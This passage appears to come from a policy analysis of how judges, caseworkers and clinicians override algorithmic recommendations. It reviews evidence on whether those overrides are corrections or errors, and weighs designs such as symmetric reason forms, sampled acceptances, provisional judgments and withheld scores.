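The first row of the table assumes that the staff's least confident overrides are wrong 60 percent of the time, so the staff would have done better to accept those recommendations. Reviewers who judged their own chances accurately and cared only about being right would not have made those overrides. A burden that filters overrides by confidence therefore improves decisions only if reviewers are overconfident or have some other reason to override.

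A limit on the number of overrides raises the same issue. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides and knows how much good each would do. The caseworker's best strategy is to use an override only if it would do at least as much good now as it could be expected to do later.

For example, suppose a caseworker handles two cases and may override only once. In each case, overriding has a 50 percent chance of gaining nothing, a 25 percent chance of gaining 2 and a 25 percent chance of gaining 10. An override saved for the second case is worth 3 on average, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 in the first case but take a gain of 10. Without the limit, the caseworker would average one override and a total gain of 6. With the limit, the caseworker averages 0.625 overrides and a total gain of 4.75. The limit removes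 37.5 percent of the overrides but only 21 percent of the benefit.

In this model, no override is a mistake, so a limit can only do harm. A sensible caseworker keeps that harm small, but real caseworkers may not. Pokharel and colleagues also studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers overrode the usual assignment rule most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Families who arrive on a Friday are unlikely to have weaker claims than those who arrive on a Monday, so if the caseworkers were running short of overrides, they probably failed to make some good ones. But staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern, and the researchers had to infer the usual rule from past decisions.

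### Bail judges against an algorithm

Strong evidence from one court system indicates that overrides are often mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended detention for the 16 percent of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason, and they overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

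Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Angelova and colleagues got around this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases more or less at random among judges working at similar times. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70 percent of them and others more than 95 percent.

A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate for all defendants, where misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again. No judge did, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants.

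They then estimated the misconduct rate for defendants below various risk scores. For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, a little over 80 percent of the total, the estimated rate was 13.8 percent. By repeating this at other scores, the researchers could estimate misconduct under the algorithm at any release rate, and so compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. In this comparison, judges look worse only if they released riskier people than the algorithm would have chosen, not because they were strict or lenient.

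About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct, meaning they missed court or were rearrested. That rate is higher than the estimate for releasing everyone. Together, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. This number is rough, since it would be nearly 15 percent if the estimate for releasing everyone were one percentage point higher.

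The results depend on extending those lines. If the researchers had assumed only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. A more cautious method, which extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge, still gives at least 87 percent. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results when they counted only arrests for violent crimes, which the judges might have cared about more than missed court dates.

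These judges' poor average would be a good argument for a burden that removed their overrides at random, but about 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm, and a burden could prevent their corrections. The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a cap on override rates would not single out the less skilled judges. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode more often ended up with worse hires. A high override rate may therefore be a warning sign only in some workplaces.

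The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

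Having to write a reason might prevent some of those last overrides, because a judge can't easily cite another defendant's crime. It would probably do less to reduce the weight that less skilled judges gave to an out-of-state address, because such an address sounds like a good reason to detain someone, even though it didn't predict misconduct particularly well.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which participants predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

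### Judges who follow more recommendations to release

Comparing judges who override often with judges who rarely do comes closer to measuring the overrides that a burden might remove. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, made this comparison in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (2024). When the tool recommended release, 15 percent of judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent.

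The judges who followed the tool most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Yet the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more often.

The stricter judges' defendants did not reoffend less, which suggests that most of these judges' additional overrides detained people without making the public safer. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could follow the tool more often with no effect on public safety.

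Equal recidivism rates don't prove that the stricter judges misjudged the risk. Jail prevents people from committing crimes outside while they are held, but those who lose a job or home because of it may be more likely to offend later. These effects could cancel out, in which case the overrides would have done little for public safety, even though the judges' predictions about the period before trial might have been right. Recidivism rates also leave out missed court dates.

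Another reason this comparison may not predict the effect of a form is that some judges follow the tool because they agree with it, whereas a form would put pressure on judges who don't. Those who disagree might give up only the overrides they care about least and continue to detain the defendants who frighten them most. The comparison also covers only recommendations to release, so it can't show what a court loses when a judge hesitates to override a recommendation to detain.

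### When Allegheny's tool displayed the wrong scores

Evidence from the Allegheny hotline is more favourable to overrides. A fault in the tool's first version caused some database searches to return zeros, as if parts of a family's history didn't exist. Staff saw the resulting scores, and researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the two sets of scores to test whether staff followed the mistaken ones.

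When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the referrals that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. These decisions look sensible in hindsight. Among the referrals staff investigated in this range, the agency accepted the family for services in more than half of the underestimated cases, but in only 15 percent of the others.

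Staff could still find the correct history in the county's records, which probably helped. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) again found that the hotline's staff compensated for scores that were too low, but found no evidence that this ability depended on experience. Access to the records may therefore have mattered more than training.

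The fault didn't affect families at random. Missing history should distort the score most for families with a lot of history, and the calls about those families may also have been more worrying. Staff might have responded to the call without noticing anything odd about the score. The override would still correct the error, but it would be weaker evidence that staff can spot a faulty algorithm.

At the time, staff needed special approval to close a referral with a high-risk flag, but not to investigate a family despite a low score. The evidence that overrides were corrections is weaker for the closures. Staff investigated 66 percent of all flagged referrals and 57 percent of those that the tool had flagged by mistake, so they resisted the mistaken flags slightly more but still investigated most of those families.

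The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the mistakenly flagged referrals with similar referrals that had no flag. Staff appeared more likely to investigate the flagged referrals, and those investigations appeared less likely to show that the family needed services. This is compatible with staff resisting mistaken flags more than correct ones, because they can do so and still follow some mistaken flags.

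Critics of one-sided burdens would expect this, since staff seem to have corrected the tool well when overriding it was easy and less well when doing so required approval. But the later version had only 41 mistakenly flagged referrals, so a measured rate of 57 percent would be consistent with a true rate from about 42 to 72 percent. The increase in investigations had a p-value of 0.02, which doesn't meet the paper's strict standard of 0.01. The flag may also have alarmed staff regardless of the approval rule.

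People don't always notice an algorithm's worst mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Allegheny's staff could check the score against a caller's account and a separate set of records. Reviewers without such information may be unable to tell which recommendations are bad.

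### Two comparisons of racial gaps

Another way to judge overrides is by whether they make decisions fairer. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with a hypothetical in which the tool decided alone and every referral with a score of 15 or more was investigated. The table shows the share of children whose referrals led, or would have led, to an investigation.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
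|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff, with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

By disagreeing with the tool, staff more than halved the racial gap in investigation rates that it would have produced alone. Staff declined to investigate 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all White children when the tool alone would have investigated them. They also investigated some children whom the tool would have left out, about 13 percent of Black children and nearly 20 percent of White children.

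Rittenhouse and colleagues find that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but both findings can be true because the studies make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't, while Cheng and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with the tool alone. Staff with the tool can make better decisions than either staff or the tool alone.

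The studies also measure the gap differently. Cheng and colleagues compare all Black and White children in the data, while Rittenhouse and colleagues report their main improvement among high-risk referrals. The two gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose the tool flags 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 White children, and staff investigate half of the unflagged children in both groups.

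| | Flagged Black children investigated | Flagged White children investigated | Gap among flagged children | Gap among all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a default | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 8 points |
| After a default | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 9 points |

In this invented example, the default treats flagged children equally, but the overall gap grows because more Black children have a flag. A burden that discouraged overrides could therefore look fairer among flagged children but less fair among all children.

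The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* finds that the racial gap in investigation rates was 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. Staff investigated 68 percent of referrals involving Black children before the tool and 62 percent afterwards, while the rate for other referrals fell from 59 to 53 percent. The gap would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. These results agree with those of Cheng and colleagues about the tool alone, but don't confirm that introducing the tool reduced the overall gap.

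A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the overrides were right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that different rates could be justified if one group of children faced more danger. They also found that the tool predicted its target outcomes, such as placement in foster care, better than the staff did. By that standard, many of the overrides were errors.

But staff were often deciding something other than what the score predicted. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a referral with a score of 20 about a child who was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to close the referral because an investigation would serve no purpose. That might have been the better decision even if the score was an accurate prediction.

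The racial comparison also provides little evidence about the override burden, because many of the disagreements behind the 9-point gap did not require a written reason. Staff needed one only to close a referral that met the threshold for the high-risk flag.

### Were clinicians right to override alerts?

Clinicians override so many alerts that some of the overrides must be correct, unless the alerts are extraordinarily good. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46 to 96 percent. It argues that software designers should treat each override as valuable information, because an expert familiar with the patient preferred a different action. This applies to overrides that the clinician thought about, but dismissing an alert without reading it reveals little about which action the doctor prefers.

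Pharmacists who reviewed a small sample of overrides in Riyadh judged most of them appropriate. That usually means the prescription was reasonable, which is a lower standard than showing that the patient did better because of it. Such reviews also sample only the overrides that doctors made, so the pharmacists would never see those that a form might have discouraged.

Departures from treatment guidelines have a worse record. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and colleagues on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that most departures were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and that many doctors did no better than random choice. But they also cite work by Finkelstein and colleagues showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know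 more about when the guidelines don't apply.

Two of the hospital trials give limited evidence about which overrides a burden prevents. The treatment delays in Philadelphia suggest that the required phone call stopped at least some corrections. In Boston and Los Angeles, requiring written justifications reduced prescriptions that the guidelines advised against, so the overrides it prevented were errors by that standard.

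### The experiment that is missing

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varies the burden at random and then measures the quality of the overrides it prevents. The Philadelphia painkiller trial and the opioid trial varied whether clinicians had to respond or give a reason, but they counted prescriptions without establishing which patients needed the drug. The studies of bail judges and of Allegheny's faulty scores assess decision quality, but nobody varied the burden in either place.

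The simplest experiment would require reviewers to give a reason for overriding in a random half of cases. Suppose that without the requirement they override 100 of every 1,000 recommendations and are right in 60 of those overrides. With it, they override 50 of every 1,000 and are right in 40. The requirement would then have prevented 20 corrections and 30 errors per 1,000 recommendations.

With 1,000 recommendations in each group, that net gain of 10 correct decisions would have a margin of error of about 24, so the true effect might easily be harmful. With 10,000 in each group, the gain would be 100 and the margin about 76. A hospital could collect 20,000 alerts quickly, but a hotline with eight high-risk flags a day would need almost seven years to collect as many.

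It would be quicker to have reviewers enter a decision first, then tell a random half of those who chose to override that they must write a reason. The researchers could see exactly which overrides the reviewers withdrew. Suppose supervisors at that hotline initially want to override 30 percent of the flags and withdraw a third of those overrides when they have to explain them. The experiment would produce about 146 withdrawn overrides a year and reach 200 after about 17 months, enough to estimate the share that were corrections to within about seven percentage points.

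Supervisors might stick to a decision more firmly after entering it, as the Douglas County teams usually did, and this would make the form's effect look smaller than it is. They might also learn to avoid the form by entering "investigate" from the start.

At a hotline, though, withdrawn overrides are easier to check than completed ones. If a supervisor withdraws an override of a high-risk flag, an investigator goes to the home, and the county learns whether the child was in danger or the family needed help. Courts could also check withdrawn overrides of recommendations to release, because the defendant goes free and the court can see what happens. If a judge withdraws an override of a recommendation to detain, the defendant stays in jail, and researchers would again have to estimate what that person would have done if released.

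## Ways to make the burden less one-sided

An agency can narrow the gap in effort between accepting and overriding a recommendation by requiring more work to accept or less to override. The reviewer's threshold in the earlier formula depends only on the difference in effort, so if both choices take equal work, k cancels out and the threshold returns to one-half, however long the forms are.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives a good reason to try making the burden less one-sided. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task, and only some had to correct the errors they flagged. For those participants the burden was one-sided, because accepting a suggestion required no correction. They put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected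 fewer errors, so removing the extra work would probably not solve the whole problem. Annotation is very different from child welfare or bail decisions, but the researchers knew the right answers, which hospitals and courts rarely do.

To compare how much time the alternatives take, suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations, reviewers override 50 of them, and each written reason takes 10 minutes.

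| Who has to write a reason | Reasons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who override | 50 | 8 hours |
| The same, plus a random 5% of the 950 acceptances | 97 or 98 | 16 hours |
| A random 10% of all decisions | 100 | 17 hours |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 167 hours |

At 8 minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 recommendations takes 133 hours, so explaining every decision at this length would more than double the work.

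### A brief reason for every decision

The simplest symmetric design shows the same text box to people who accept and people who override. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with students in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. In the other, 64 students also had to write a reason either way.

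Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent in the other group. They accepted 86 percent of the sound ones, compared with 81 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The requirement therefore seems to have made them more discerning, not just more suspicious of all suggestions.

Extra clicks alone made little difference. Of the students who could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32 percent did, compared with 31 percent of those who decided on each suggestion without giving reasons. Among students who had to write reasons, 16 percent accepted all eight.

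This is encouraging evidence for asking people to explain agreement, but it doesn't show how a symmetric form compares with a one-sided one, because no group had to explain only its rejections. The suggestions were also flawed half the time, far more often than most reviewers would see. Someone who finds a mistake in only one case in fifty may stop looking.

The main objection to requiring reasons for both accepting and overriding recommendations is that more writing produces more boilerplate and leaves less time for each case. Tao and colleagues' results partly support this objection. When students accepted flawed suggestions, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding", and some students pasted the same words into several boxes. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Most of the others said it didn't suit their argument,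 which would have been a poor reason to reject a real theory.

The time needed to give reasons depends heavily on what counts as one. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about 121 seconds to 297, about 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, reasons for all 1,000 recommendations would take about six hours, less than the eight hours needed for 50 longer explanations. But a later reader may learn very little from a reason written in 22 seconds.

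An agency could also prompt staff to think without making them write anything. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who received reflective questions from the AI became better at following its correct suggestions and rejecting its incorrect ones. Questions leave no record for an auditor, though, and staff who see the same ones every day may stop reading them.

### Reasons for a sample of acceptances

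Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances takes much less of reviewers' time than asking on every one. The software should pick the sample after the reviewer clicks "accept", since reviewers who know in advance which cases are selected may examine only those carefully. It should also let reviewers change their decision while writing their reasons.

Suppose 76 of the 950 acceptances, or 8 percent, are wrong. A 5 percent sample of acceptances would contain about four of these errors on average and have roughly a 98 percent chance of containing at least one. Records of overrides would contain none, however thorough the explanations. This is the best reply to the objection that reviewers will write boilerplate, because an auditor could still find a wrong acceptance in the sample even if the reviewer wrote only "agree with score".

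The auditor still has to reopen the case, because a plausible reason doesn't prove that the decision was right. Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove much either. If 1 percent of acceptances were wrong, a sample of this size would include none of them about 60 percent of the time, so a careful agency would combine several months of results.

Sampling evens out the burden much less. An override would still take ten minutes of writing, compared with an average of half a minute for an acceptance. For the reviewer in the earlier example who feels a quarter of the harm from a wrong decision, the threshold for overriding would fall only from 90 to 88 percent. A reviewer who dislikes being caught without a good reason might respond more strongly, but that is a guess, and sampling needs its own experiment.

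Requiring reasons for a random tenth of all decisions would take about the same time and eliminate the difference in burden between overriding and accepting. But the agency would lose about 45 of the 50 override explanations, which analysts may need to find faults in the tool. An agency that mainly wants to learn from overrides should keep all the explanations and add the sample of acceptances. If it is more worried that the form deters people from overriding, the random tenth is better.

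### Reasons triggered by the outcome

In *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, Smith (2026) proposes that courts give written reasons for every bail ruling other than release on recognizance. The rule would apply regardless of the risk score's recommendation, as in the earlier example of a court that asks judges to explain detentions.

Smith deliberately exempts release to make it more attractive to judges who are short of time. The burden is therefore still one-sided with respect to the outcome, but it doesn't consistently favour the algorithm. If 300 of the 1,000 rulings in the invented caseload fell short of release, the explanations would take 50 hours.

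When Illinois abolished cash bail, it also required judges to make written findings whenever they detained someone before trial. Smith cites research that found the median hearing grew from 4 minutes to 16 and judges began to explain their decisions in more detail. Jail populations fell slightly, perhaps because judges now detain some people who would previously have paid bail. The end of cash bail could explain all of these changes, so they are only weak evidence of the writing requirement's effect.

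The main criticism of requiring written explanations is their cost. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, police arrested more than 50,000 people on misdemeanor charges in 2015, and bail hearings typically lasted a minute or two. A federal district court ordered written reasons for requiring money bail from people who couldn't pay. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed that requirement because it didn't think the Constitution demanded "50,000 written opinions per year". It considered spoken, case-specific reasons enough. At 10 minutes each, 50,000 written explanations would take about 8,300 hours, the work of roughly four full-time officials. That would be expensive, but it doesn't seem impossible for a county that large.

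Smith replies that if courts can't explain their decisions, they are handling too many cases. Smith would welcome the disruption if it led judges to release more people or prosecutors to charge fewer. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's other argument, that writing makes judges think harder. A judge who releases someone to avoid ten minutes of typing has not thought harder about the case. The result may still be good if many detentions are needless, but then the rule works by making release easier, including in some cases where release is dangerous.

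Smith acknowledges that judges may write almost nothing, as they did in Kentucky, and suggests consequences for failing to explain a ruling. A second judge could review the ruling using only the written explanation and order release if that explanation was empty. Release could also be automatic if the judge missed a deadline for writing it.

Without something like this, courts can ignore the rule with little risk. North Carolina's appeals court declined to act on missing written reasons unless the defendant showed that the omission caused harm. Defendants appeal only about eight in every 10,000 misdemeanor convictions, so higher courts would rarely see a bad explanation. Smith also cites research showing that judges complied about 13.5 percent of the time with a different law, which requires them to make findings in securities lawsuits.

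### Judgment before the score

An agency can also ask reviewers to enter a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard laboratory version, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final prediction. Comparing the two predictions shows how much the advice changed their minds.

Recording a provisional decision in every case would show an agency where reviewers disagreed with a recommendation but then followed it, which an override log can't show. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with 80 of the 1,000 recommendations but override only 50. The other 30 are an obvious place to look for errors that reviewers could have corrected but didn't. If each provisional decision takes 30 seconds to enter, all 1,000 take about 8 hours, the same as explaining the overrides.

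A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), offers some support for the general idea. It found that the most effective designs against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, encourage people to verify that output independently. But recording a first answer doesn't stop the advice from influencing the final one. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* answered before they saw the AI's estimate, and on average they still moved about halfway towards it. That could be sensible if both estimates were equally good.

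The opposite risk is that people defend a decision because they have already entered it. The Douglas County teams took a position first and then explained away most of the scores that contradicted it. If the score is usually right in such disputes, this design could make decisions worse.

It would also require changing when the reviewer sees the recommendation. In Allegheny, the county would have to hide the score until the supervisor had entered a view. Managers would need to be careful with the results too. If they questioned supervisors about every change of mind, supervisors might start entering whatever they expected the tool to recommend.

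### Shorter forms

Reducing the work of overriding often takes less total time than adding work to accepting. If a one-minute menu replaces a ten-minute written reason, the 50 overrides take less than an hour. A 15-second menu for all 1,000 decisions would take about four hours, half as long as written reasons for overrides alone, so a short form can apply equally to accepting and overriding without taking much time.

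The reasons on a checklist have to fit the decision, unlike the hospital menus that offered pregnancy as a reason for dismissing a drug interaction. The checklist also has to show how each factor affected the decision. In Cullman County, Alabama, judges setting bail tick the factors they considered from a list of 14, with space for others. As Smith recounts, a federal district court objected that a tick beside "reputation, character, and health" didn't show whether these had helped or hurt the defendant. The Eleventh Circuit accepted the form anyway, reasoning that most of the factors were either present or absent.

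The district court's objection is stronger if the purpose is to let someone check the decision. Oklahoma's optional bail form, approved in October 2025, partly avoids the problem with separate boxes for defendants who can afford bail and those who can't. A child welfare form could similarly have supervisors mark whether each factor made them more or less worried. Smith thinks checklists can remind judges of relevant factors and help auditors compare decisions, but expects them to encourage less thought than writing does.

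### Protected time and useful replies

Even a sensible form discourages overrides if filling it in makes people fall behind on their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who oversee AI need real authority, which means overriding must not harm their careers when managers measure how many cases they finish. Managers in the invented office could set aside 8 hours for the 50 overrides and lower the expected caseload to match.

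Giving reviewers protected time for overrides requires no extra writing from them, and the agency covers time that would otherwise come out of other cases. Managers should credit roughly the time an override takes. If they counted each override as three finished cases, a reviewer who was behind could catch up by overriding good recommendations. The evidence for protected time is indirect and comes mainly from laboratory findings that people under time pressure rely more on advice.

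Replying to the reasons staff give for overrides helps in a different way, by making them more worthwhile to write. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports discussions with 12 screeners and supervisors in Allegheny about ten ways to redesign or add to the tool. Staff strongly favoured ideas that would help them understand the tool, give them more control or let them provide feedback. Some ideas that appeal to statisticians, such as comparing a family with similar past cases, made them uncomfortable.

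Replying to 50 override reasons, at 10 minutes each, would take an analyst another 8 hours. In a good reply, the analyst could tell a supervisor that the score already included a parent's time out of jail, or admit that the supervisor had found a fault. If analysts never admitted faults, staff would soon conclude, as some in Allegheny did, that the purpose was to defend the score.

The interviews show what staff wanted, not whether it would improve their decisions. Kawakami and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's prediction led people to rely on it even when it was badly wrong. A reply after the decision should carry less of this risk, especially if it includes what later happened to the family.

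### Withholding the recommendation

An agency could also withhold some recommendations. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) suggest that an algorithm should give no recommendation when it is unsure of the best action. The reviewer then has nothing to override and, in their model, no extra blame to fear.

Their earlier example shows how this works when the reviewer sees a recommendation but no score. In that example, the risky action goes badly if the two random numbers add up to 1 or more. Suppose the algorithm now returns "don't know" when its number is in the middle third. The table gives wrong decisions per 10,000 cases, with L = 100.

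| Extra blame for a mistaken override | Recommendation in every case | "Don't know" in the middle third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 833 |
| Δ = 100 | 1,389 | 895 |

In this case, "don't know" adds information, because the reviewer can infer from it that the algorithm's number is neither high nor low. That prevents 417 mistakes even without blame. With blame, it prevents 494, because it also keeps reviewers in the middle third from following recommendations out of fear.

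Withholding a numerical score, by contrast, destroys information. In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, the chance of a bad outcome is the average of the two numbers, and the reviewer can work out the algorithm's number from its score. A reviewer who does not fear blame makes the best possible decisions when shown every score, so hiding any of them can only make those decisions worse.

Now suppose the reviewer faces extra blame of Δ = L for choosing the risky action when the algorithm's number is above 0.5 and the outcome is bad. Fear of this blame causes about 154 more wrong decisions per 10,000 cases. In all of them, the reviewer chooses the safe action needlessly, as when a judge detains someone who should be released.

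If the algorithm hides scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the reviewer can't tell 0.41 from 0.59 and treats both as 0.5. The lost information causes about 3 wrong decisions per 10,000 cases. But the reviewer also stops choosing the cautious action merely because the score is slightly above 0.5, which prevents about 56 wrong decisions per 10,000. A score near the cut-off gives only a little information about which action is better, yet in this example the reviewer takes the full blame for ignoring the recommendation.

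About 102 of the 154 additional mistakes remain, because the reviewer still sees the high scores and fears blame for ignoring them. Withholding also does nothing about high-confidence errors, such as those from an algorithm that counts a jailed father as part of the household. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving a recommendation less often when reviewers follow it too readily. For instance, if judges are afraid to release anyone the tool recommends detaining, the tool should recommend detention only at a higher level of risk.

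The benefit also depends on no one being blamed for withholding a score. If a released defendant commits a serious crime and reporters discover that the court had hidden a score of 0.58, the judge and the agency may both regret the policy. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that people may not treat a missing recommendation as neutral if it suggests a particularly high or low score. In Allegheny's milder version of the policy, many middling scores have no default, but supervisors still see the number.

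People may also react to silence in ways the model leaves out. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while others received it on only some and knew that the AI advised selectively. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, so the advice was equally good in both groups.

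When the AI was sometimes silent, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, and those who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to the self-rated experts needing less mental effort to reconcile the advice with their own views. When the AI advised every time, the self-rated experts accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, but this decline was smaller when the AI was sometimes silent.

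This is good news for an agency whose experts reject too much sound advice. But if an agency withholds some recommendations to make its staff more independent, experienced reviewers might defer more to those that remain. The advice in the experiment was always appropriate, so the experiment can't show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.
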